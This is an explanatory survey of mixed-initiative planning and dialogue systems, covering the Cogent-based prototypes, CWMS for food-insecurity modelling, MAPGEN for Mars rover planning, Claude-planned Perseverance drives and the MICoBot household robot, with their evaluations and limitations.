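Galescu and colleagues describe six prototypes built on Cogent, all within a research program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each one needed its own behavioral agent and its own templates for wording replies. The agents in turn coordinated programs that did the specialized work:

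| System | What the person and the system do | Specialized part |
|---|---|---|
| Cabot | Plan and build block structures, negotiating their roles and the design | Planning and acting in a simulated blocks world |
| Cabot-L | The person teaches the system what a kind of block structure is | Perception of real blocks and learning from examples |
| BoB | Build and test explanations in molecular biology | Biological databases, causal models and simulators |
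| Musica | Write and edit a musical score | A model of how people perceive music, and knowledge of existing pieces |
| SMILEE | Take turns placing pieces in a symmetrical pattern | Playing the game and explaining moves |
| Aesop | The person directs an animated story | Software for creating scenes and characters |

Musica and Aesop mostly followed the user's instructions, so only the other four systems tested mixed initiative. BoB and Musica needed additions to the language software, mainly to recognize specialized names, and Galescu and colleagues made these additions themselves.

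BoB shows how a system can contribute to a plan or model that a person is building. In one session, a biologist wants to explain how a drug reduces the amount of a protein that it does not target directly. The biologist states that one protein activates another. BoB adds this to the model but warns that something seems to be missing, and suggests specifying that the first protein must be active. The biologist restates the step with this correction. BoB then confirms that the drug reduces the amount of the protein in the finished model.

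Allen and colleagues report a study in which eight biologists worked on three problems, with 30 minutes for each. They used BoB with occasional help from someone who knew the system, BoB alone, or ordinary online sources. The problems were too hard for most people to finish in the time, so an outside evaluator, the MITRE Corporation, scored progress on four parts of the work. The average scores were as follows:

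| Part of the work | BoB with help | BoB alone | Online sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant information (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Tracing paths from drug to protein (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Building a model (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Running simulations (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Total (0 to 4) | 2.50 | 2.06 | 1.50 |

BoB responded appropriately to 72% of the biologists' 491 inputs, and when it did not, users could often rephrase the request and carry on. The biologists did better with BoB, but when they used BoB alone, almost half of its lead over online sources came from running simulations. BoB had simulators built in, so part of the benefit may have come from convenient tools rather than the conversation. Comparing BoB with the same tools used through ordinary menus would have separated these two effects.

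MITRE also tested BoB with 124 inputs that included indirect questions and spelling mistakes, and BoB scored 88%. It scored 75% on a separate measure of whether it contributed to the work as well as answering questions. MITRE expected scores above 60% to give users a good experience.

### CWMS and food insecurity in Sudan

Developers wrote the behavioral agent from scratch for each of the six systems. In *Dialogue as Collaborative Problem Solving* (2018, published in a 2019 volume of *Advances in Cognitive Systems*), Allen, Teng and Galescu tried to make this component reusable too. The paper describes the Collaborative World Modeling System (CWMS), which helps analysts combine existing simulations of crops, trade and food supply.

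Combining simulations by hand is slow. One national study in Australia took a large team two years, and running simulations manually accounted for more than half the effort.

In the sample conversation, an analyst asks CWMS to analyze food insecurity in Sudan in the coming year. CWMS suggests looking at child malnourishment and, when the analyst agrees, offers to compute a baseline estimate from available data. The analyst accepts, and CWMS reports that about 39% of children are malnourished.

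The behavioral agent gets this far by moving through a network of states. In each state it works privately until it reaches something that needs the user's agreement:

1. It looks for a measurable sign of food insecurity. One of its programs, an economic model called IMPACT, can calculate child malnourishment, so CWMS proposes using that.
2. It looks for a way to estimate the figure and proposes the baseline calculation.
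3. It runs IMPACT and reports the result.

The agent moves to the next state only after a joint decision, no matter who proposed it. The analyst could have suggested child malnourishment, and CWMS could have agreed. The dialogue manager tracks who proposed and accepted what, while the behavioral agent handles only the resulting joint decisions.

The analyst asks, "What if 2019 is an El Nino year?" without ever explicitly accepting the 39% figure. CWMS first checks whether the question makes sense as a next step, determines that it does, and treats the figure as accepted. As in TRAINS-95, the system could therefore mishear an objection and treat it as acceptance.

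To answer the question, CWMS combines several programs, each of which declares its inputs and outputs when it starts up. For example, pSIMS, a crop simulator, declares a location, a crop and a planting year between 1980 and 2010 as required inputs, an amount of fertilizer as an optional input, and the size of the harvest as its output. CWMS looks for a chain in which each program's output can serve as the next one's input. In the chain it finds, pSIMS turns weather into food production, a trade model called ABN turns production into available food, and IMPACT turns available food into a malnourishment rate. Other components convert units and formats where necessary.

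This chain needs detailed weather data for 2019, which does not exist yet. CWMS therefore adds a step that simulates 30 past years and averages the harvests, giving more weight to recent years and to those with an El Niño. It shows the analyst this plan and asks, "Does that look good?" The analyst can accept, reject or change the plan, and here accepts it. CWMS runs the chain and reports that the percentage of malnourished children "increases by 5%." This could mean a rise from 39% to 44%, or only to about 41%.

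When the analyst asks how to reduce the increase, CWMS has no specific answer. It displays a graph of the causes it has information on, and the analyst suggests changing the planting date. CWMS offers to test this. It simulates planting at weekly intervals, from a month before the usual date to a month after, and finds that planting one week early works best.

Allen and colleagues describe this behavioral agent as domain-independent but task-specific. It contains procedures for general activities such as building a causal model, comparing the effects of different inputs and analyzing a situation. Knowledge of crops and trade is in the simulators and their declarations. In principle, a developer could replace these with simulators of traffic or disease without changing the agent.

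However, nobody had yet tried this. Allen and colleagues demonstrate the agent only on world modeling, so they do not show that it would work in a second domain. They also hand-built the shared vocabulary used in the simulators' declarations, and a new domain would need its own. They present CWMS as a prototype and report no tests with analysts.

### Collagen and Disco

Charles Rich and Candace Sidner had already separated conversation from subject matter in another way with their framework, Collagen. It implements part of the theory of SharedPlans, which Sidner had helped to develop. The general part of Collagen manages the collaboration, while developers supply a library of tasks and recipes for their application. According to Blaylock and Allen, Collagen is for building agents that help a person carry out a plan in something the agent and the person share, such as a computer program.

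Collagen can avoid much of the difficulty of understanding language. Blaylock and colleagues explain that it works out what the user could sensibly say at each point and lists the options. "Let's do X" proposes a task, "How do I...?" asks for a recipe, and "Where are we?" asks for a summary of progress. The user picks one, so the system does not have to guess what the user intends. However, users cannot say anything the list leaves out.

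Collagen represents each contribution as an operator, such as ProposeForAccept or AcceptProposal, applied to an action or a recipe. These two operators correspond roughly to *begin* and *complete* in Blaylock and Allen's collaborative problem-solving model. Blaylock and Allen argue that their model covers more, including evaluations, constraints on solutions and grounding.

Disco, the successor to Collagen, uses hierarchical task networks, which break each task into smaller ones. In 2012 Rich and Sidner used Disco to partly automate the writing of dialogue trees, the branching scripts that determine what a virtual character can say.

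Allen and colleagues use a similar system, RavenClaw, to explain how a tree of tasks can guide a conversation. Booking a meeting room, for example, breaks down into logging in, specifying the room, searching for one and discussing the results. RavenClaw works through the tree and keeps a stack of the tasks it has started. If it asks when the user needs a room and the user says "Gavett Hall at 3PM Tuesday," it can record the building as well as the time, because the larger task of specifying the room is still on the stack.

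To show what such trees miss, Allen and colleagues quote a real office conversation. A visitor asks what first-class postage to Mexico costs. The administrator doesn't know, and the visitor asks how to find out. The administrator asks whether the visitor wants to know the price or just wants to mail the letter. The visitor only wants to mail it, so the administrator offers to attach a charge slip and let the post office work out the price. Most of this conversation is about what the goal is, and a tree of steps for mailing letters would not contain that discussion.

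A developer could add a step for clarifying goals to such a tree, but could not foresee every way a goal might change. CWMS also depends on hand-written networks, but they are written for kinds of activity, such as analyzing a situation, whereas a Disco developer has to write one for each application. The CWMS approach should save work when someone moves to a new subject, but Allen and colleagues did not build the same application both ways to find out how much.

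### How independent the shell is

The group had long hoped for domain independence. In 2003, Blaylock and colleagues acknowledged that the parts of TRIPS that recognized intentions, chose what to do and planned replies were domain-specific and "still quite underdeveloped." SAMMIE, a later system for controlling a music player, used the same model and had some general rules, such as answering with the matching item when a user's request matched exactly one. But Beinborn notes that SAMMIE still needed domain-specific rules for actions that returned a result, such as creating a playlist.

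In 2018, Galescu and colleagues wrote that none of the earlier prototypes had achieved the goal, including the one Ferguson and Allen had based on a formal theory of joint activity. The same team had built all the prototypes, and each one tied the collaborative part closely to the application. Allen, Teng and Galescu add that each one relied on domain-specific heuristics to recognize what users intended.

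Cogent comes much closer. Independent teams developed five of the six systems built with it and decided for themselves what these should do. Galescu and colleagues explained the messages to the teams and fixed the parser when it failed, but every system used the same grammar and dialogue manager.

Still, much of the work of understanding users had moved into the behavioral agent. Allen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that developers had to encode most of the common-sense inference there, both to work out what users meant and to plan responses. Cogent is domain-independent partly because its design assigns anything that depends on the domain to another component. This division is useful because a programmer working with biologists can write an agent without knowing how to parse English. But it does not show that most of the difficulty lies in the general part, as the second hypothesis requires.

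The six systems also vary more in subject than in activity. In most of them, the person and the system build something piece by piece, whether a tower, a causal model, a score or a story. They provide less evidence about activities such as bargaining or scheduling among people with conflicting demands.

Allen and colleagues argued that a framework is hard to evaluate directly, and that its worth lies in the range of systems people can build with it and how easily they can do so. The six prototypes are good evidence of range. Ease can also be measured, for example by timing two teams as they build the same system, one with Cogent and one without, but neither Galescu and colleagues nor Allen and colleagues report such a comparison.

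### What language models replace

In 2020, Allen and colleagues thought that dialogue systems trained on example conversations were unlikely to cope with complex tasks, because more complex tasks have more possible states and replies, and developers would need more examples to cover them.

Large language models have made the language part of this argument obsolete. A developer can now build a program that discusses both crops and genes without a hand-built vocabulary, a hundred rules about indirect requests, or reply templates. The models can also supply much of the common-sense inference that Cogent's users had to write into their behavioral agents.

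In the 2025 comparison of assistants for heart-failure patients, the ChatGPT-based assistant was much better than the purpose-built one at understanding descriptions of portions, but it often failed to follow its instructions. Newer models may follow instructions better, but instructions in a prompt are still not enforced the way Cogent's messages are. Cogent's dialogue manager declares a joint commitment only after it has recorded consent from both sides.

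A language model also does not replace domain-specific programs. It may accept a request to build a blue tower of five blocks, but the system still needs a way to count the blocks. CWMS needed crop simulators to estimate a harvest, and a language-model agent would need them or some other source of evidence. Developers now often connect such programs to language models by describing the programs' inputs and outputs, and the simulators in CWMS provided similar descriptions.

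The problem-solving state is easier to overlook. A model that has only a transcript must work out again at every turn which suggestions the two parties adopted and which they only discussed. Developers can store this information separately, along with a rule about whose consent each step needs. In the ASSIST-HF trial, for example, the trial's procedure, not the language model, required a cardiologist to review every recommendation. A program that enforces such a rule needs only a reliable record of each decision, and can work with any language model.

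## MAPGEN: planning the daily work of the Mars rovers

NASA staff used a mixed-initiative planner every day to run two rovers on Mars, whereas the Rochester group's planners were prototypes. The rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed in January 2004 to look for evidence of past water. Operators used a program called MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator) to plan what each rover would do the next day. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) reports that MAPGEN and the tools around it produced nearly 2,000 plans in a little over two years.

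Operators used a mouse, menus and forms to edit activities on a timeline, rather than talking to MAPGEN. This avoided much of the difficulty of recognizing intentions, because dragging an activity to 10:45 specifies both the activity and the time the operator wants. But MAPGEN still could not determine why she had moved it.

Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues explain in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that the program did not ask operators for help. The operator directed the work and judged the plan, while MAPGEN enforced constraints in the background and built parts of the plan on request. It could add supporting steps, choose times and leave out activities that did not fit. Its initiative was narrower than that of TRIPS or Chester, which could ask the user a question.

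### A new plan every sol

A Martian day, or sol, is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, and the mission was designed to send both rovers new commands every sol. The staff wanted to wait for the latest data but had to finish before the next chance to transmit, which left them 19.5 hours for the whole cycle:

1. Scientists and engineers studied the data from the previous sol.
2. The scientists requested observations. They had only a rough idea of how much energy and other resources the rover would have, so the mission encouraged them to ask for too much rather than too little.
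3. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner combined these requests with engineering work and used MAPGEN to build a detailed plan. It had to obey the flight rules, which set out how to operate the rover safely.
4. The operator presented the plan at an approval meeting. Scientists and mission specialists criticized it and, if all went well, accepted it with at most minor changes.
5. The staff turned the plan into low-level commands, checked them and sent them to Mars.

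The scientists asked for more than a rover could do, so someone always had to decide what to leave out. Aghevli and colleagues describe scientists giving up rover time in exchange for more on a later sol. MAPGEN had priorities for the activities but no information about these trades.

### How MAPGEN kept a plan consistent

MAPGEN's developers combined two existing programs. APGEN, a plan editor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), displayed each activity at a fixed time. It could point out a broken rule but not help fix it. EUROPA, a planner from NASA's Ames Research Center, handled the constraint reasoning. The developers also wrote a separate Constraint Editor for requirements that applied only to a particular sol, such as leaving at least 30 minutes between two atmospheric measurements.

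*MAPGEN*, by Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, compares the system with an ordinary editor, using the example of a photo that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. The ordinary editor lets the user schedule the photo at any time, then reports a violation if it falls outside that period. In MAPGEN, the user can't drag the photo past the edge of the period.

To make this possible, EUROPA treated the start and end of every activity as variables. Most of its constraints limited the difference between two times *x* and *y*:

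*y* − *x* ≤ *c*

A set of such constraints is called a simple temporal network. A standard algorithm can quickly find the earliest and latest permitted value of each variable. Every time between these limits belongs to at least one schedule that satisfies all the constraints. The plan was therefore a family of schedules, and the screen displayed one of them. If the operator moved an activity within its limits, MAPGEN could always find times for the others.

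Some rules do not fit this form. A rover must not move its arm while driving, so arm work must finish before the drive starts or begin after it ends. EUROPA chose one order and added it to the network as an ordinary constraint. The developers called these "expedient" constraints because the choice was arbitrary.

In an invented example, the rover must measure dust on its own body with an arm instrument, which takes 60 minutes and cannot start before 9:00. It must also finish a 90-minute drive by 13:30 and start taking a picture of the new site within 30 minutes of arriving. EUROPA has put the arm work before the drive. The operator drags the start of the arm work from 9:30 to 10:45.

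| Activity | Start before the edit | Permitted start times before the edit | Start after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm work | 9:30 | 9:00 to 11:00 | 10:45 |
| Drive | 11:00 | 10:00 to 12:00 | 11:45 |
| Picture | 12:40 | 11:30 to 14:00 | 13:15 |

The arm work now ends at 11:45, so the drive can no longer start at 11:00. It could start at any time from 11:45 to 12:00, and MAPGEN picks 11:45 because that is closest to the time the operator had chosen. The rover then arrives at 13:15, which is now the earliest it can take the picture.

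The operator cannot drag the arm work past 11:00, because a later start would make the drive finish after 13:30. But she may want the arm work to follow the drive, which only EUROPA's arbitrary choice of order prevents. MAPGEN's "super-move" lifted the expedient constraints until she had finished moving the activity. She could then move the arm work to 14:00 and leave the drive and the picture at their original times.

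Like TRIPS, MAPGEN followed a principle of minimal change, but applied it to the times of activities. It kept a reference schedule, updated after each change, and displayed the closest schedule that satisfied the constraints. The reference schedule itself did not have to satisfy them, so an operator could sketch a rough plan and ask MAPGEN to complete it, and the planner would try to keep activities near the times she had chosen.

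### Which automatic functions operators used

MAPGEN offered three main levels of automation. With "plan all", the planner tried to fit in as many of the scientists' requests as possible. With "plan selected goals", the operator picked some requests and the planner added them to the existing plan. With "place selected goals", the operator picked one activity and an approximate time, and the planner tried to schedule it as close to that time as possible. To keep the operator from waiting too long, the planner limited its effort on each activity according to that activity's priority, and left out any activity it couldn't place within the limit.

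"Plan all" produced plans with close to the largest possible number of observations, but operators rarely used it because the plans had no intuitive structure and the operator had to explain and defend them at the approval meeting. Early user tests had already shown that people found a plan built entirely by the program too hard to analyze in the time available.

Instead, operators often used "plan selected goals" to add a few requests at a time. Bresina and colleagues say that repeating this gave a result similar to "plan all". But operators could understand and adjust each addition before making the next, and they had a complete plan ready at almost any point.

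This is some of the best evidence so far that people want to build a plan jointly with a program even when the program can write the whole plan. It comes from developers who observed trained staff doing their jobs but do not report how often operators used each function. It partly conflicts with the Rochester group's "look then leap" cycle, in which the system quickly offers a complete solution. The Rochester system planned train routes, which may have only a few stops, while a rover plan contains many interacting activities.

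The approval meeting may have mattered as much as the size of the plan. In a paper for the *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan, 2005), Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens argue that a planning system should help explain its plans when its operator has to answer to others. They add that when the stakes are high, the operator should be able to scrutinize the plan, and a person should approve it before anyone carries it out.

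Operators also had knowledge that the planner lacked. A scientist could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, for example, but could not enter a preference for times closer to noon. The developers also could not fully encode which cuts would do the least damage to the science, or how hard a plan would be to turn into commands. "Plan all" could therefore schedule many observations and still produce a worse plan.

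### The explanations they wanted

Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations their clearest lesson. Operators especially needed to know why MAPGEN could not do something, such as insert an activity at a particular time or move it past a limit.

MAPGEN could display a minimal "nogood", a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were removed. Operators found this useful when editing constraints. When they were building a plan, however, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used the function, for debugging.

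These lists were so long partly because people and the planner built the plan in stages. When an operator added an activity, its constraints might conflict with orderings EUROPA had already chosen. Many of those orderings involved small steps inside larger activities, steps the operator might never have looked at.

The developers tried grouping related constraints, which typically cut the lists to a tenth of their length. A conflict of 300 constraints would still leave 30 items. They also considered letting the operator expand each item, since a short summary could itself be puzzling.

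Language models offer another way to make such explanations readable. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes using one to explain a separate planner's routes to people who don't know how the planner works. This could spare an operator from reading hundreds of constraints. But unlike a nogood, which states a conflict exactly, a fluent explanation may give the wrong reason, so the operator would need a way to check it against the planner's constraints.

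Bresina and colleagues also list questions that a better system would answer, such as what would have to be cut to make time for a longer drive, or which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole did not. Answering such questions about possible changes to a plan would help scientists and engineers negotiate over it.

Operators also wanted to limit what the planner could change, for example by fixing part of the timeline or a group of activities in place. A participant in the TRAINS-96 experiment had similarly asked for a way to lock a finished route.

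### A planner that waits to be asked

MAPGEN always kept its plan consistent, but operators sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while they worked. The mission might also authorize an exception, or the planner's model might contain a mistake. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never got the chance to build it.

Enforcing the rules automatically also made MAPGEN harder for operators to understand. Aghevli and colleagues found it could be "very disconcerting" for activities to jump around for no apparent reason, even when the planner was correcting a violation. MAPGEN kept its changes small, but even small changes can be confusing without an explanation.

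For the Phoenix lander and the next rover mission, the Mars Science Laboratory, Aghevli and colleagues therefore designed the planner to list violations and try to explain them, but to leave them in place unless the user selects "Fix Violations". The planner then reschedules activities, or removes them if it cannot repair the plan otherwise. It marks each activity it has moved, displays the change and lets the user undo it.

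Aghevli and colleagues describe this as more mixed-initiative than MAPGEN, although the planner did less on its own. The user had more control over which of the planner's changes became part of the plan, and could also accept a plan that was invalid by the planner's rules, which MAPGEN did not allow.

### How much MAPGEN helped

Ai-Chang and colleagues, some of whom developed MAPGEN, wrote that it let engineers build more complex plans and achieve more science in less time than they otherwise could have. This is the developers' judgment, as they gave no figures and did not compare MAPGEN with planning in APGEN alone.

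*Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that staff were still using MAPGEN after more than two years. This shows that MAPGEN was good enough for a demanding job. It is weaker evidence of how much MAPGEN improved the plans, because the tool was a required part of a fixed chain of tools.

*The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes a later planner that runs on the Perseverance rover and makes scheduling decisions on the spot to waste less time and energy. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that this software, delivered in late 2023, raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. That gain comes from reacting to events on Mars, so it does not indicate how much MAPGEN achieved by helping people plan in advance.

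### Drives planned by a language model

Planning a drive differs from scheduling a sol. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover directly. Human drivers study the terrain and lay out waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart, for the rover to follow. A mistake can strand the rover, as happened in 2009 when Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

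Anthropic's language model Claude generated the waypoints for two Perseverance drives, on December 8 and 10, 2025. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analyzed images from an orbiting camera and ground slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and then produced a continuous route with waypoints.

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-meter segments, critiqued its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, developed for the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

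The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands would work with its software and to predict its position and any hazards. They also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. One part of the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. Perseverance drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second.

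JPL says that the AI created the route without input from human route planners, using the same imagery and data they rely on. According to Anthropic, however, people edited the route using pictures that Claude did not have, which qualifies both claims. The edit also shows what a human check can add, since Claude could not have used those pictures when it reviewed its own work.

MAPGEN's operators built plans piece by piece, whereas the drivers reviewed a finished proposal. Reviewing may be easier for a route than for a day's timetable, because a person can lay a route over a picture and look for problems, while the reasons for a timetable are spread across many constraints. But two drives are too few to show whether reviewers would catch a serious mistake, especially once they were used to good routes.

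The drives are also a limited test of the waypoints, because Perseverance does much of its own steering. Its AutoNav software uses pictures of the ground ahead to choose a safe path between waypoints. The Straits Times' *NASA’s Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* reports that the project manager told Reuters the rover makes 90% of its drives autonomously. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* says that after the December 10 drive, planners could use a visualization tool to see why the rover had chosen one path over others.

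Anthropic reports that the engineers expect Claude to halve the time needed to plan a route, but neither account includes planning times for the two drives. In August 2026, Loupia described NASA as still testing an AI tool for preparing the rover's routes (*Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*).

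## MICoBot: a robot and a person dividing the steps of a task

MICoBot is a household robot that shares physical work with a person, and the two negotiate only over who will do each step. The Mars rovers' planners never have to decide this, because the rovers carry out their plans alone. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how either the robot or the person can propose a division of the work, and either can accept or refuse. A person assembling a toy car might say, "Please bring me the drill so that I can put on the wheels." This gives the robot one step and the person the next.

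The negotiation covers less than it did in TRIPS. Both sides start with the same list of steps in a fixed order, and they cannot add or remove any. For example, the person cannot ask the robot to pick up an extra drink while it is at the fridge. They also have to take turns, because MICoBot does not support doing two steps at once or working on the same step together.

### From a remark to an action

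MICoBot makes decisions at three levels. At the top, a meta-planner, the language model GPT-4o, turns the conversation into a strategy. It receives the person's latest remark, the state of the task, the list of steps and about 15 worked examples, then writes two pieces of code. One adds the person's wishes to the allocation problem as constraints, such as "the person does the wheels." The other determines how to choose the next action, including whether to talk further before acting.

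The planner runs this code to go through every possible way of dividing the remaining steps (256 when eight steps remain) and picks the best one that satisfies the constraints. If none does, perhaps because the person insists that the robot do something it can't, the planner drops the person's most recent request and tries again.

If the next step belongs to the robot, the action executor finds the object with a camera and plans the movements of the base and arm. If the step belongs to the person, the executor asks the person for help, using wording from GPT-4o. MICoBot groups small steps in conversation so that it doesn't have to negotiate over each one.

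Cogent, the earlier dialogue shell, tracked proposals and acceptances with a fixed set of messages. MICoBot instead relies on newly written code, which can be wrong. Yu and colleagues checked 59 of the meta-planner's programs from six sessions and found 53 correct. If the code repeatedly fails to run, MICoBot tries again without the person's latest remark.

### What a step costs

The planner compares the robot and the person by giving each step a cost in time. Yu and colleagues write this as a sum of negative values to maximize, which is the same as choosing the division with the lowest total cost:

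robot's cost = *T*<sub>R</sub>

person's cost = *α* × *T*<sub>H</sub> / *p*

*T*<sub>R</sub> is the robot's expected time on the step. A failed attempt counts as a long delay, so a low chance of success raises *T*<sub>R</sub>. Yu and colleagues estimated these times and failure rates by running the robot's skills in a simulator. *T*<sub>H</sub> is the person's time, which a language model estimates, plus the time to walk to the object. MICoBot assumes that a person who agrees to do a step always succeeds.

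The factor *α* sets how much more the person's time counts than the robot's, and was 10 in the physical trials. The last term, *p*, is the probability that the person will agree to help, which a language model estimates from the tone and content of the conversation.

In an invented example, a robot and a person are packing a present. The robot can carry the box to the table in 40 seconds. It has an 80% chance of putting the gift in the box in 30 seconds, and otherwise reaches the time limit of 300 seconds, so its expected time is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 300 = 84 seconds. It cannot cut tape, so it would always take the full 300 seconds on that step. The person would need 20 seconds to carry the box, 5 to put the gift in it and 6 to cut the tape.

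| Step | Robot's cost | Person's cost when *p* = 0.8 | Person's cost when *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the box to the table | 40 | 250 | 500 |
| Put the gift in the box | 84 | 62.5 | 125 |
| Cut the tape | 300 | 75 | 150 |

At first the robot estimates *p* at 0.8. It carries the box and asks the person to put the gift in. She says she is busy, and the estimate falls to 0.4. The robot now has the lower cost for putting the gift in the box, so it does this itself. It still plans to ask her to cut the tape. But if the estimate fell below 0.2, her cost for the tape would exceed 300, and the formula alone would assign the cutting to the robot, which cannot do it. A planner therefore has to rule out impossible steps separately or assign failure a very high cost.

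In a simulated five-step example, Yu and colleagues set *α* to only 0.3, so the robot began by assigning every step to the person. After one refusal, the estimate of *p* fell to 0.25, and the robot took over three of the steps.

The formula treats a person's request to do a step as a constraint, but a refusal only lowers *p*, so the robot may ask again. In one session, friendly remarks such as "Thank you" and "good job" raised the estimate of *p*. A higher *p* makes the formula more likely to assign steps to the person, so a polite user could end up doing more of the work than a grumpy one.

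### Trials in a mock apartment

Yu and colleagues tested MICoBot with 18 people and a Tiago, a wheeled robot with an arm. Six people worked on each of three tasks: pouring a package into a bowl, assembling a toy car and packing a gift box. The tasks had five to eight steps. Participants sat on a couch and could do their own work, as if they were busy at home. Each person did their task twice, once with MICoBot and once with a language model that divided the steps without MICoBot's planner. The order was random.

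| Measure | MICoBot | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the pouring task | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Completed the toy car | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Completed the gift box | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Person's work per trial | 94 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Robot's requests for help per trial | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Requests the person accepted at first | 55% | 70% |
| Requests accepted after negotiation | 86% | 75% |
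| Overall satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

MICoBot completed 78% of its trials, compared with 28% for the language model alone. According to the project's website, *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 78% of participants also preferred it. An earlier version of the paper gave success rates of 61% and 0%. The scores for the car and the gift box were the same in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from the pouring task.

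The language model failed mostly because it lacked information about the robot's limits. In all six gift-box trials, it assigned the robot a step the robot couldn't do, either putting on the lid or cutting tape. It had a list of the robot's skills but not the success estimates that MICoBot's planner used. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing the robot's limits at least as much as the value of negotiating. A fairer test would give the same estimates to the language model, preferably a newer one.

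People also did more work with MICoBot. Yu and colleagues had proposed a secondary measure, the success rate divided by the seconds of human work, and the language model alone scored higher on it, at 1.19 to MICoBot's 0.83. This is partly because the toy car needed so much human work, an average of 197 seconds with MICoBot. Saving people work is of little use if the car is left unfinished, so the ratio is less informative than the success rates.

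MICoBot failed in four trials. In one, the robot didn't let go of the drill, and in another it knocked a bow off the gift box. In a third, a participant wanted the robot to do something that was neither in the plan nor within its abilities, and refused to go on when it said it couldn't. In another gift-box trial, the participant turned down the robot's request and its alternative proposals twice in a row, which ended the trial under the experiment's rules.

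Negotiation often changed people's minds. In one session, a participant refused twice and the estimate of *p* fell to 0.05. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors. The participant accepted its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. The explanation was a reasonable way to persuade someone because it was true and relevant. But participants had come for a study of working with a robot, so they may have been easier to persuade than someone at home who wants to be left alone. The formula also has no penalty for asking again.

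In the study, an experimenter had to confirm each of the robot's physical actions on a laptop and could block any that looked unsafe. The negotiation itself did not give participants this protection.

### How much the person's initiative helped

Yu and colleagues also simulated the pouring task with a language model playing the person. They varied the simulated person's mood and willingness to help, and ran 80 trials of each system, including versions of MICoBot with one feature removed.

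| System | Successful trials out of 80 |
|---|---|
| MICoBot | 51 |
| MICoBot without the estimate of willingness | 50 |
| MICoBot where only the robot can start a conversation | 46 |
| MICoBot that discusses every small step | 38 |
| Random division of the steps | 38 |
| Language model alone | 36 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 30 |
| MICoBot where only the person can start a conversation | 4 |

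The robot had to be able to ask for help, because it could not do one of the steps. The evidence for letting the person take the initiative is weaker, with five extra successes in 80 trials. People may still value being able to claim a step, even if it does not raise the success rate.

The estimate of willingness made almost no difference to success, but it slightly reduced the person's share of the steps, from 28% to 25%. Yu and colleagues also compared 33 estimates from the physical trials with the share of requests the person had accepted so far, and found an average error of 0.11. Because that share covers only past requests, the error does not show how well MICoBot could predict the person's next answer.

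### When help is worth asking for

MICoBot predicts whether a person will agree to help, but it assumes that the help will work. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) does not make that assumption. Its robot explores places such as tunnels while a remote operator supervises. When the robot gets stuck, the operator can give it a point to head for, but a novice may choose a bad one.

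Jiang and colleagues trained the robot on records of past missions to predict how much progress it would make in a given situation with and without help. They measured the value of help by how much new ground the robot covered afterwards, not by how willing the operator was to help. In simulation and with real operators, the robot explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. It improved novices' results without making experts' results worse.

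A robot may also need information from a person rather than labor. In simulations for *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a robot that chose when to ask its human partner questions succeeded every time, as did one that asked about everything. A robot that never asked succeeded in 71% of simple tasks and 40% of complex ones.

The value of talking also depends on what the partners can see. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, simulated agents sharing a kitchen while new orders kept arriving. Each agent spoke when it was too uncertain about who was doing what. When the agents could see everything, talking made little difference, because they could infer each other's jobs from their actions. When they couldn't see everything, the talking agents finished an average of 18 time steps sooner. These agents could only state what they thought the division of tasks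 was, not bargain over it as a person can with MICoBot.

### Reasons for wanting to do a step

MICoBot's formula measures a person's effort only in time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that effort also depends on how strenuous a step is, how physically capable the person is and how much she enjoys doing it. On their project website, they add that people may prefer to do the sensitive steps themselves and leave the tedious ones to the robot.

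The formula can favor the opposite. With *α* at 10 and a fully willing person, a parent who could sort a child's medicines in 10 seconds has a cost of 100. A robot that takes 90 seconds has a lower cost, so it gets the job. The parent can claim the step, and the planner will treat her claim as a constraint, but she has to think of this before the robot starts. The constraint also records only which step she wants, not why, so it would not lead MICoBot to leave the next sensitive step to her.

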